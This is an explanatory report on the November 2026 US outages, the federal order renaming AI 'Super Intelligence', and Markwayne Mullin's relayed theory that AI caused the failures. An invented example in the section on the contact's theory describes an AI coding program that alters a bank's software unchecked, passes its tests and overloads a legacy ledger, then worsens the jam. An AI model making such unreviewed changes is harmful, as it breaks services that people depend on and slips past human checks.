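# What the Trump administration said about the November 2026 outages, and Markwayne Mullin's "SI" remark

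## The outages of November 2026 and the government's new name for AI

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, a run of computer failures in the United States interrupted email, air travel, bank payments and the internal network of an intelligence agency. The failures came so close together that people asked whether they had a single cause. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, repeated on Fox News an unnamed contact's view that "it's the SI". The letters stand for "Super Intelligence", which has been the executive branch's official name for artificial intelligence (AI) since September 2026. The White House instead described separate failures that happened as the country patched and upgraded its systems. How seriously to take Mullin's remark depends partly on what had failed and partly on what "SI" means when a federal official uses it.

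### Six days of failures

In order of date, these were the main failures:

- 12–13 November: Microsoft's email and office services, worldwide, for about 24 hours
- 13 November: airline departures across the United States, for four to five hours
- 16 November: online banking and payments at JPMorgan Chase, until the evening
- 16 November: an internal system at United Airlines, which the airline fixed the same day
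- 17 November: the classified internal network of the National Security Agency, for some hours

The first complaints about Microsoft came in at 11:17 a.m. Eastern on the Thursday. Nearly 12 hours into the outage, Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of faults, had received more than 97,000 reports in the United States about the email program Outlook, over 38,000 about the Microsoft 365 office suite and about 4,500 about Teams, a chat and meetings service, according to *Microsoft outage nears 12-hour mark, with no clear timeline for full recovery* (Pala, 2026). Most people who lose access to their email never file a report, so these totals undercount the users affected. *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the outage affected 74 countries. It also affected companies and some government operations, according to CBS News' *Microsoft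 battling major worldwide outage* (2026).

Email was the worst affected service. Users could not open their mailboxes or send or receive messages. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) also lists many other affected services, including file storage (SharePoint and OneDrive), the AI assistant Copilot, the security product Defender and a printing service. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the email failure lasted almost 24 hours and that no mail was lost, but advises readers to check that anything important they sent on the Thursday or Friday arrived.

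On Friday afternoon, shortly after Microsoft's customers got their email back, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps departing aircraft on the ground. It lasted "over four hours" according to Stoddard (2026), *Nationwide ground stop lifted, but delays will linger*, and about five according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) reported that it was the first nationwide stop since January 2023 and only the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001. ABC News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) described it as the longest in 25 years.

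The number of cancelled flights is less certain. PBS and ABC reported only "thousands" in their headlines the next morning. Two more exact figures in circulation are about 12,000 for the first day, a Friday, and up to 20,000 for the whole disruption, which continued through the weekend. These figures need not conflict, and together they would put as many as 8,000 cancellations after the Friday. But 20,000 is an upper limit, so the actual total may be lower.

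On Monday 16 November a fault at JPMorgan Chase left thousands of bank customers struggling to get into their accounts or send money through Zelle, a payment service that large American banks own jointly. Customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank reported problems on Downdetector. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quotes a Chase spokesman who called it "not a systemic issue" and said customers of other banks noticed it only when the other side of their transaction was at Chase. U.S. Bank said the fault had not directly affected its own systems, and the company that runs Zelle said its network was fully operational. Chase transactions were going through normally by the evening, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chase, United restore services after technical outages*. Chase said its customers had kept access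 to their accounts and funds throughout, although some transactions were slow, which seems to conflict with complaints from people who could not see their balances.

An internal system at United Airlines also went down that day, delaying departing flights. The disruption was far smaller than that from the ground stop, and United announced on the Monday that it had fixed the problem.

The last failure on the list affected NSANet, the classified internal network used by employees of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reported that an unnamed defense official told the Associated Press on Tuesday 17 November that the network was down. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026)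 reported instead that the network was working intermittently and had not shut down completely. The agency opened late and staggered arrivals at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, so that tens of thousands of people would not all sign in at once.

No public source gives a more precise duration than Al-Monitor's *NSA's secret communications system suffers hourslong outage* (2026). The NSA acknowledged a "temporary degradation" that affected some internal systems, and said its "mission-critical capabilities" were fully operational. One of Matishak's sources said NSANet had been unstable for weeks. If that is right, 17 November is mainly when outsiders learned of the problem, and the failures seem to fall on consecutive working days partly because of when the news got out.

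Other services failed the same week but drew less notice. Apple's status page showed full outages of Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare support that Tuesday. Tucker and Toropin's Associated Press report included these outages in the series.

### The agencies involved

Mullin heads the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the cabinet department responsible for border security, immigration enforcement, disaster response and protecting civilian infrastructure. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian government bodies and private companies defend their computer systems. The FAA, part of the Department of Transportation, regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), then Jay Clayton, coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and advises the president on what they find.

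Mullin therefore spoke as head of the department that contains the government's main civilian cyber-defence agency, but he does not run air traffic control or the NSA's network.

### How "AI" became "SI"

Donald Trump objected to the word "artificial" well before the order that banned it. In July 2025, at a summit on AI in Washington, he complained that he disliked the name and wanted it changed. Little came of this until September 2026, when he raised it again in a poll on Truth Social, his social network, and in a speech at the United Nations. The State Department acted before it had any formal instruction from him. By 23 September it had told diplomats in its international organizations bureau to write "super intelligence" in all communications, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026).

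The formal instruction came on 29 September, in an executive order published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed it after a summit with technology executives, who signed a separate accord on SI the same day. The stated reason for the change is that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined "artificial intelligence".

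The order's central sentence directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms, and declares that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on a small website that tracks public commitments, quotes the sentence from the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else the executive branch writes that is not a statute.

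The order's limits matter for judging how well agencies have complied. It sets no date by which they must switch to the new term, and they may leave anything published before 29 September unchanged, including old titles, according to Inside the Suits. Only Congress can change statutes, and Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, the day after the signing, that the existing legal definitions stood unchanged for now. The order's only deadline concerns a future law. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, which made the draft due on 28 November, eleven days after the NSA outage.

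### SI is not superintelligence

Until Congress passes such a law, the order changes the label but keeps the existing definition. Super Intelligence means whatever federal law already calls "artificial intelligence", and the order cites the relevant section of the US Code. That section covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This is broad enough to include a frontier chatbot, a spam filter, or a program that forecasts how many passengers will turn up for a flight.

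Researchers use a very similar term, "superintelligence", written as one word without capitals, for a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Giella (2026) compares the two usages in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a Newsweek report of 6 December. She quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The government's term, SI, includes even spam filters, to which Wang's warning would not apply.

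In official usage, "SI did this" means "AI did this" and implies nothing about how capable the AI was or whether anyone had lost control of it. On its face, Mullin's "the SI" is the name the president had ordered him to use. A listener who knew only how researchers use the term could easily hear a much more alarming claim.

Newspapers, lawyers and Trump himself have also added to the confusion. Newspapers and lawyers often spell the government's term as one word, as Newsweek did in its headline. Trump uses the term sometimes as a label and sometimes as a description. In early November he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that China's President Xi was "all in to SI, as I call it", and then added that the technology "really is super intelligence". On 4 December he again defended the term as the more accurate one, but said that "sometimes it might be too super" and that some care was needed.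 That last remark makes little sense under the order's definition, because it assumes that "super" describes how powerful the systems are.

### How far the name has spread

The White House adopted the new term immediately in its documents but more slowly on its website. As Inside the Suits noticed, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued with the order, applies the term retroactively to the previous administration's "SI policies" but keeps the original title of "America's AI Action Plan". On 2 October, three days after the order, the menu on the White House home page still included "Lead the World in AI". On the same day, AI.gov, the administration's site for its AI policy, used "AI" 45 times and did not use "Super Intelligence".

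By 29 October, the menu had changed to "Lead the World in SI", though it still contained one "AI.Gov" link. AI.gov was now titled "SI.gov" and no longer used the old abbreviation. These word counts come from one small site, but its pages are public. The order set no deadline, so pages that were updated late did not violate it.

The departments then adopted the new name too. On 20 October, DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that an internal cable had extended the September instruction from one bureau to the whole department. It covered emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records. The NSA's website now lists a "Super Intelligence Security Center" in the menu above the agency's statement about its own outage. Trump had announced a "Super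 Intelligence Force" on 4 October, with Clayton, the DNI, among its leaders. Newsweek calls it a task force and names Clayton as its head. So when Clayton spoke for the administration about the outages, he was also one of the officials in charge of its AI policy.

Trump publicly called people who still used the old term "the enemy". On 27 October he promised that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the term from all relevant documents, although his order a month earlier had already largely done so.

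Even so, the old name was still in use in December. Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but that the websites of some of the largest departments used both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, introduces it as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects on its list have "AI" in their names. Some of this is probably inertia. Researchers who chose a project's name and acronym before September will be reluctant to change them, and nothing in the order clearly requires them to.

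The order binds nobody outside the executive branch, and the new name has caught on much less there. Some technology executives used it, half in jest or as marketing. Elon Musk wrote of "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", and Michael Dell put the term at the top of a product announcement. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed his own order, dated 30 September, which has state agencies keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted on 1 December that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general. He would reserve it for a large language model that had reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly what researchers originally meant by the word.

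## What Mullin said about "the SI"

Mullin spoke publicly about the outages on 13, 15, 16, 17 and 18 November. He made the remark about "the SI" on 16 November, and was quoting somebody else.

### 13 to 15 November

Mullin took questions on the White House lawn while the ground stop of Friday 13 November was still in force. A reporter raised the possibility that AI was involved in the failure. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, adding that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point". Hendrix (2026) quotes the exchange word for word in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* and remarks that Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

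Whether or not he was joking, Mullin's correction shows that he uses "SI" to mean AI of any kind. The reporter asked about AI, and Mullin changed the name and then answered the same question. The term has the same meaning in the September order that directed the executive branch to use it.

Mullin sounded surer that the country was safe. Shivaram (2026), in *DHS head Markwayne Mullin says there is not a threat*, reported from the White House that afternoon that Mullin saw no threat to the United States. According to Raw Story's *'Wasn't supposed to tell the truth'* (2026), he also told a joint press conference there that the outage appeared to stem from new equipment, and he used the verb "overwhelming" for its effect. So he was already thinking of something new being too much for something else before he talked to his tech industry contact on the Monday.

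On Sunday 15 November, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked Mullin whether a foreign government or a hacker could have flooded the air traffic system's routers in Arkansas with data. Mullin answered that he doesn't believe in coincidences until he is proven wrong, and that "right now, I'm being proved wrong". Asked whether sabotage was still a possibility, he said, "Possibly." *Trump Goon Serves Up Dizzying Word Salad on Flight Chaos* (Francis, 2026) reported that he then blamed the ground stop on a 50-year-old system "with 98 percent certainty". This seems to be the first time the figure appeared, and here it referred to his confidence that old equipment was the cause.

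### The Hannity interview

The following evening, a few hours after the trouble at the banks, Mullin appeared on Sean Hannity's programme on Fox News. Hannity said that five separate problems in a row would make anyone suspicious, that some people were starting to panic, and asked what Mullin wanted to tell the country. Griffing (2026), in *Trump DHS Chief Offers His Theory On Tech Outages*, has the fullest transcript of the answer. Mullin passed on claims from two other parties and added some of his own:

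| What Mullin said, in order | Whose claim it was |
|---|---|
| He partly shared Hannity's suspicion, because he doesn't "always believe in coincidences" | Mullin's |
| There was no traffic to suggest a cyberattack, and the failures were "all individually unrelated" | CISA's, as Mullin reported it |
| "I believe that it's the SI" | The unnamed contact's, as Mullin reported it |
| "These programs aren't designed to work as fast as SI is" | The contact's, as Mullin reported it |
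| A program that writes code starts fixing itself, which is like a change order on a house, and the effects overrun slower systems | The contact's, apparently in Mullin's words |
| "That kind of makes sense to me" | Mullin's |
| It was 98% certain that "we're not seeing a cyber attack": nobody had claimed one and the traffic wasn't there | Mullin's, resting at least partly on CISA |
| Nothing pointed to a connection, other than what the contact had told him | Mullin's |
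| The contact had briefed him about three hours earlier | Mullin's |

The fifth row is the hardest to attribute. Griffing closes the contact's quotation marks before mentioning the code-writing program, which makes the house comparison look like Mullin's own. But right after the comparison, Mullin said "That was the conversation I had today", which attributes the whole explanation to the contact, though some of the phrasing is probably Mullin's.

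Mullin said the theory made sense to him "because" he was almost certain that there had been no cyberattack. This argument by elimination is weak, since an attack and AI were not the only possible causes. An ordinary software bug could also have been the cause, as could worn-out equipment, which Mullin himself had blamed for the ground stop the day before.

CISA had told Mullin that the failures were unrelated, but the contact's theory would give several of them something in common. Mullin seems to have noticed this, because he named the theory as the one exception (second-to-last row). Both claims could be true. CISA may have meant that no single event or attacker linked the failures, while the contact may have meant that the same kind of change was straining many systems at once.

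### Quotations that leave out the contact

In the passage, Mullin repeats a guess he heard from a contact and finds plausible. If the contact is left out, the head of Homeland Security appears to have reached a finding that CISA had not given him.

Several outlets did leave out the contact, at least where most people look. The summary accompanying Fortune's *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) states that Mullin told Fox News that super intelligence was behind the failures, then quotes "I believe that it's the SI" as if the belief were his. The article itself mentions the contact, but it also credits Mullin with calling the incidents "all individually unrelated", which was CISA's judgement. Both errors present opinions Mullin was relaying as his own.

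Newsweek's headline for Edwards (2026), *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, went further and presented one man's guess as the department's position. Raw Story's *'Wheels are coming off'* (2026) says Mullin blamed the outages on AI. In Futurism, Tangermann's *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (2026) quotes the conversation with the contact at some length, yet says Mullin "strongly suggested" AI was to blame, which overstates "kind of makes sense."

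Lack of space doesn't excuse leaving Mullin's contact out of a headline, since the Washington Examiner mentioned the contact in its headline for Carter (2026), *Mullin says expert blamed AI for outages as Duffy calls situation 'head-scratcher'*. Gilmour (2026), *'Brain Mush'*, erred the other way by understating how plausible Mullin found the theory. It reported that he admitted the theory barely sounded plausible, when he had said that it made some sense to him. It also collected early reactions, including a post in which the data analyst Nate Silver asked what the government was doing about the outages if it thought AI was behind them, although Mullin had attributed the theory to "one guy".

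Journalists also had trouble explaining the letters "SI". Edwards correctly replaced them with "[artificial intelligence]". A day later, in the same magazine, Backus (2026), in *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark*, kept the mention of the contact but explained the letters as "[superintelligence]", researchers' much more alarming term. Mullin described a program that writes and repairs code, and companies use such programs every day. The contact may even have said "AI", and Mullin, under orders to use the new name, may have changed it to "SI".

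### How the contact's theory works

Mullin explained the theory in only a few sentences, so this account fills in some of the steps. A company installs an AI program that can write code, and the program finds and repairs a fault in the company's software. Some of the other software that depends on the repaired part is old and built for slower work. It now receives requests faster than its designers expected, or in a form they did not plan for, and it falls behind. Anything that relies on the old software then fails too. If the AI program responds to each new failure with another repair, the failures can spread further.

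In construction, a change order is an amendment to the agreed plans after work has started. If the owners of a half-built house move the kitchen, the water pipes and wiring have to move too, and perhaps a wall that holds up the floor above. As Mullin put it, "When you change one thing in a house, everything else starts changing." The comparison is a good one, but on a well-run building site the plumber and the electrician hear about a change order before anyone cuts a pipe. The contact's worry, if Mullin relayed it properly, was about changes made without that warning.

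An invented example shows how a correct repair can do this. A bank's phone app shows customers their balances, which it gets from an old central computer called the ledger. Customers open the balance screen 400 times a second. The ledger can answer only 100 requests a second, so years ago a programmer made the app store a copy of each balance for a minute. Most customers see the copy, so only 80 requests a second reach the ledger.

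Customers complain that their balances are out of date, and the bank gives the complaint to an AI program, which removes the stored copies of the balances. Every balance is now correct, and the app passes its tests. But all 400 requests a second now go to the ledger, and the queue grows by 300 every second. After ten seconds, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half a minute to get a response. The app times out after five seconds and retries, which makes the queue longer. Card payments and transfers use the same ledger, so they get stuck too, although nobody has changed their code. If the AI program then detects the failed requests and tries to fix the app by making it retry sooner, the queue gets even longer.

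A human programmer could delete the stored copies for the same reason, and programmers have been making this kind of mistake for decades. But AI could work faster, and if a program makes many repairs a day, the one colleague who remembers why the copies were there has less time to catch the mistake.

The phrase "as fast as SI is" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI sends work to old systems faster than they can process it, which would call for more capacity. Or it could mean that AI changes software faster than people can check what depends on it, which would call for slower, better-tested changes. Mullin's talk of systems being "overrun" suits the first meaning, while the house comparison suits the second. Whether either meaning fits the actual failures depends on what the operators found.

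### CNBC and Congress

On Tuesday 17 November Mullin went on CNBC's *Squawk Box*, where the anchors Joe Kernen and Becky Quick questioned him more sharply than Hannity had. He narrowed the theory, saying that the ground stop came from 50-year-old equipment with copper wire where there should have been fibre, and was a "completely separate issue" from the trouble at the other companies. He had not made that exception on Monday, though Hannity's question covered the ground stop.

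He also revealed a little more about the contact, whom he called "actually the owner" of a leading technology business. As on Fox, he made a point of saying that it wasn't Elon Musk. Rosciglione (2026), in *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages*, quotes the second version of the theory, which is vaguer than the first. Mullin said that computers used to be more powerful than the technology people ran on them, and that now they can't keep up. This version leaves out the program that repairs itself, the house and the term "SI", and is close to a complaint about old hardware. From the CNBC interview alone, it would be hard to tell that the contact's theory concerned AI.

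In the interview, Quick cited James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander, who had said on the same programme that three such failures made him begin to suspect a cyber problem. Mullin replied that Stavridis was making assumptions and didn't have the facts, and said of himself, "I deal with facts every single day". Yet he then went straight on to the theory of a man he would not name, as *'Seems Like More Than a Coincidence'* (Boniello, 2026) shows.

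In the interview, Mullin also suggested that large companies should do upgrades in the middle of the night, as cellphone companies do, and warn customers that a scheduled upgrade might cause short disruptions. The next day, he told the House Homeland Security Committee that the administration would hold a call with companies about announcing upgrades in advance, according to Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. "We're not pressuring the industry to do it," he said. His reason was the "tremendous amount of fear" that builds up online when services fail without explanation.

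A notice of this kind would not stop the bank's ledger in the example above from jamming, but customers could make urgent payments a day early, and if something did break, the announced upgrade would be an obvious place to look for the cause. With security patches, which fix flaws an attacker could use, attackers might learn from a detailed advance notice that there is a flaw to look for. Giving only the time and the services affected would avoid most of that risk.

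Matishak thought Mullin's tone was different at the hearing, where Mullin focused on ruling out an attack by adversaries. Matishak also describes the television remarks as drawing on "unnamed tech executives". Mullin did tell Hannity that he had been talking to the tech industry, but in both interviews he credited the theory to one man.

### What the 98% could rest on

Mullin gave the same figure on four consecutive days, for four different statements:

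- 15 November: the ground stop was the fault of a 50-year-old system
- 16 November: "we're not seeing a cyber attack"
- 17 November: "this isn't a cyber attack"
- 18 November: the outages had "nothing to do with our adversaries hacking or going after our systems"

These versions are not equivalent. Old equipment could be at fault in a way that has nothing to do with the banks. An attack could have happened without anyone seeing it. The last version, from the Associated Press' *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages* (2026), is about adversaries, which might not include a domestic criminal or a resentful employee. A calculated probability would also have changed at least a little as the bank failures and then the NSA's network trouble joined the list and investigators learned more. When Quick pressed him, Mullin began "90—", broke off to say that "nothing's 100%", and settled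 on 98. The number is best read as "almost certain".

He had grounds for being almost certain. On Monday he said that CISA had found no suspicious traffic and that nobody had claimed responsibility. He also said something about seeing footprints go in and out, which is hard to interpret. On Wednesday the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, told the same committee that his cyber teams had been involved from the first day and had found "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity. Lichtenberg reported that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase had each given a technical explanation, although the FAA was still looking for the root cause of its failure.

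The weakest of these grounds is that no one had claimed responsibility. A gang that wants a ransom or a reputation has a reason to come forward, but a government at war may have strong reasons to stay silent. Quick pointed out that if she were Iran, with which the United States was at war, she would keep quiet to avoid being bombed.

How much the missing traffic proves depends on how good the investigators are at spotting attacks. Let p be the chance of an attack before anyone looks, and d the share of such attacks that investigators would have detected by now. If they find nothing, and would also find nothing had there been no attack, the chance that an attack took place anyway is

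p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

To bring this down to 2%, someone who started at one chance in ten needs investigators who catch about 82% of attacks. Someone who started at even odds, as a nervous viewer might after five failures, needs them to catch about 98%. So Mullin and a sceptical viewer could agree on all the evidence and still reach different numbers. The figure also depends on CISA. The Associated Press noted that the agency lost staff in the previous year's cuts and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025.

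It is also unclear whether the 98% applied to each of Hannity's five problems or to all five together. If it applied to each, and the problems really were unrelated, the chance that none of them was an attack would be 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90%. To be 98% sure about all five together, Mullin would have needed to be about 99.6% sure of each.

Whatever its basis, the figure doesn't show whether AI was to blame. Accidentally breaking a bank's software is not a cyberattack, whether an AI program or an engineer does it.

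### The case for saying it on television

Hannity had asked for something that would calm people. CISA's finding that there was no sign of an attack is reassuring, but it leaves viewers to wonder what did happen. Mullin offered a possible answer in which nobody was attacking the country. He gave CISA's view first, then told viewers that the idea came from one man, who did not want to be named and had spoken to him about three hours before. Those details gave viewers more help in discounting the idea than most people give when they pass on a rumour. The idea is also fairly ordinary. Lichtenberg observes that Mullin's description sounds more like the operators' own explanations than like a rogue superintelligence.

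Fox News' page for the six-and-a-half-minute clip, *Mullin urges Americans to 'breathe' amid tech disruptions* (2026), suggests that at least one newsroom took his message to be reassurance. The title quotes him saying that the homeland is secure and mentions neither AI nor SI.

The anonymity is harder to defend. Viewers could not judge whether the contact knew anything about the systems that had failed, and nothing Mullin said suggests that the contact had examined any of them. The owner of a technology company may also gain from a particular explanation, depending on what he sells. Raw Story's *'Madness'* (2026) recounts how critics on television seized on the three-hour-old conversation, and Stan's *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims* (2026) reports quiet complaints inside the administration. Mullin could have asked CISA's engineers about the idea before he took it to Fox.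 Waiting a day would also have let him tell Hannity's audience what he told CNBC's, that the theory did not cover the ground stop.

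## The White House account: separate failures while America hardens its systems

While Mullin was repeating his contact's theory, the officials in charge of aviation and intelligence gave their own explanations. Until 16 November they talked mostly about the ground stop and disagreed about whose fault it was. From 17 November the administration explained all the failures the same way, saying that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems and some of that work had gone wrong.

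### Blame for the ground stop

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who oversees the FAA, said at a briefing on Friday 13 November that the agency's switches and routers "got overloaded with data", and that the FAA had shut the system down because of it. Tangermann (2026), in *Transportation Secretary Unable to Explain Why Air Traffic Control Systems Were Updated*, notes that the FAA had introduced SMART, an AI tool for air traffic control, nationwide only days before. Duffy told reporters on Saturday that SMART was not to blame. When reporters asked why anyone would upgrade the network on a busy Friday afternoon, he said that safety was paramount and the work needed doing, which didn't explain the timing.

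By Saturday Duffy was also blaming L3Harris, the contractor that owns and maintains the FAA's telecommunications network and had been replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Henderson (2026) reports in *Sean Duffy Blames Contractor for Nationwide Ground Stop* that Duffy complained of contractors who take the government's money and provide "really poor service", promised to hold people accountable and did not rule out incompetence.

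He said on television the next day that when the router in El Dorado came on, a system in Amarillo, Texas, also began to flood the network. The FAA had replaced the Amarillo system about three weeks earlier.

Trump gave a different account on Monday 16 November, when he first took reporters' questions about the ground stop. ABC News' *Trump says he doesn't take 'any responsibility' for ground stop* (2026) quotes him blaming "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack". When asked what personal responsibility he took, he said none. He praised Duffy and blamed the Biden administration, which he said had "hooked up a lot of copper into glass", something he considered impossible. Engineers routinely join copper wire to glass fibre with a converter that turns electrical signals into light. The heart attack comparison is also poor, because it suggests the equipment failed on its own, when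 the network failed while a contractor was working on it.

Blaming old equipment suited an administration that wanted money to replace it. Trump said the one good result of the failure was that Congress would surely now pay. Bangura (2026), in *Duffy defends pace of FAA upgrades after outages*, reported on 17 November that the administration was pressing Congress for $50 billion for a new air traffic control system, while Duffy compared himself to Goldilocks in defending the speed of the upgrades. Congress had already approved $12.5 billion the year before, including $4.75 billion for telecommunications. When the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, backed the larger request at a House hearing on 1 December, lawmakers pointed out that the $12.5 billion was still unspent. The request may still be justified, but a shortage of money doesn't explain why a router installation went wrong.

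Associated Press' *DOT Secretary Sean Duffy keeps blaming L3Harris after FAA ground stop* (2026) reported that Duffy was still blaming L3Harris on 18 November, although investigators had not found the root cause. By then he was also complaining that the contractor had been too slow to find and isolate the faulty router. The aviation analyst John Nance had told ABC News that he doubted the system could shut out a faulty part without destabilising the rest. If he is right, the network's design is partly to blame for the delay.

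Bedford gave Congress a fuller explanation on 1 December. Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports his testimony that workers had badly installed a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line. He said he was surprised that one device at a remote site could set off a cascade of messages large enough to overwhelm the FAA's network. The next day Duffy told Congress that his department needed to supervise its contractors more closely, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). His focus was still on contractors, but his department is responsible for supervising them, so this was the nearest he came to accepting some responsibility.

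### One explanation for everything

Trump flew to Asia on 16 November and continued to play down the failures there. In Manila on Tuesday, a reporter asked whether the Chase outage concerned him. "It's life," he said, adding that "things like that happen" to the big and powerful. Thompson (2026) reported in *Deluded Trump Insists ‘Everything’s Good’ After Crisis Cripples U.S.* that Trump said "Everything's good" on 19 November. Other members of the administration acted with more urgency. Vice President JD Vance cancelled an appearance at a New York Times conference to stay in Washington for meetings about the outages.

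On Fox News, Trump's former press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, urged the White House to be more open about what it knew. *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers* (Cooper, 2026) reports that she later praised the White House for sending out Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to speak. Clayton gave an interview to Fox Business on 17 November, the day the NSA's network trouble became public. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, also spoke about the outages.

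On the morning of 18 November the White House gathered their remarks into a release, *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026). In its one-sentence summary, the administration says it sees no sign of a coordinated cyberattack, state-sponsored activity or a malign actor.

The wider claim about hardening comes less directly, through Conservative HQ, a right-wing website that published the officials' remarks on 23 November after an email exchange with the White House communications office. The site's introduction to *No Indication of a Cyberattack* says the White House explained that companies had caused separate incidents by patching vulnerabilities and upgrading old systems, with America "leading the effort to harden its digital infrastructure". The site is partisan, but news reports from 17 November confirm some of the remarks and the White House's general position.

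The officials made four claims, and they put all but the last in both a firm and a more careful version:

| Claim | Firmest version | More careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacked | Clayton: "This is not a cyberattack" | Clayton: no signs of a "coordinated" attack, and "fairly confident" of that |
| The failures were unconnected | Rubio: Microsoft's failure "has nothing to do with" the FAA's | Rubio: "no evidence" of a connection |
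| Patching and upgrading were the cause | Clayton: he thinks so "with confidence" | Rubio: the rush to patch may be contributing |
| The United States is ahead | Clayton: "it is where the U.S. is leading" | None |

Denying a "coordinated" attack leaves open the possibility that a lone criminal attacked one bank. Rubio also ruled out criminals, hackers and foreign states for each incident separately. Clayton said he was confident because the intelligence agencies know what state-sponsored activity looks like and had looked for it. He also had access to better evidence than Mullin did. CISA can look for suspicious traffic in American networks, while the agencies Clayton coordinates can also listen for foreign governments planning an attack or discussing one afterwards.

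The denial covered the outages up to that point and did not mean the danger had passed. Within days of the release, ABC News' *White House replaces national cyber director amid widespread tech outages* (2026) linked to another ABC story about a cyberattack on outside companies that serve JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Chase had blamed its 16 November failure on a software bug.

Rubio's claim that the outages were unconnected fits the operators' own explanations. Microsoft had blamed an earlier upgrade to its network capacity, the FAA a router upgrade, Chase a bug, Apple an internal update and the NSA routine maintenance. However, a shared rush to patch would itself be a connection of sorts.

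**Patching and upgrading.** Clayton said that when an organisation takes a system down to patch it, the system may not come back as expected, or it may come back but no longer pass work properly to the next one. He thought these failures were happening more because so many organisations were patching at once, and he called that "a good news story".

Price and Claman (2026), in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*, report that Clayton also traced outages, including the NSA's, to patches for a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) notes that the NSA said the trouble came during scheduled maintenance and did not name PHP as the cause. The two accounts are compatible, because scheduled maintenance often includes installing patches. But Clayton, who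 oversees the NSA's work, was more precise about the failure in public than the agency was.

Rubio was more tentative. Political Wire's *Rush to Secure Systems May Be Causing Failures* (2026) quotes a New York Times report saying he was cautious about blaming the outages on the rush to use new AI models, but accepted that the rush to patch systems before hackers with AI could break in may have contributed.

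Clayton said that SI had made it quicker to scan systems and find vulnerabilities, so it was important to patch and report them. He thought the United States was ahead in doing this. The official account therefore includes AI as the reason there was suddenly so much to patch.

He could have pointed to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026 so that government and industry could share and fix software flaws found by AI. *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Hale, 2026) describes it as an attempt to centralise that work. According to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts thought the government's promises about it were overblown but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first. The clearinghouse is some evidence of effort, but showing that the country leads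 would take a comparison with others, such as how quickly each closes known flaws, and Clayton's remark doesn't offer one. The version about hardening is safer still, because it is only about America leading the effort to harden its own infrastructure, which few other countries would try to lead.

### What hardening involves

Hardening a computer system means leaving an attacker fewer ways in. Administrators install patches, replace equipment that its maker no longer supports, turn off services nobody needs, remove permissions staff no longer use, and divide a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others.

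In September 2026 the FBI had already urged organisations to patch continuously rather than quarterly, starting with the most dangerous flaws, as Starks (2026) reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. The FBI worried that AI was making hackers more capable, which makes waiting three months to patch riskier.

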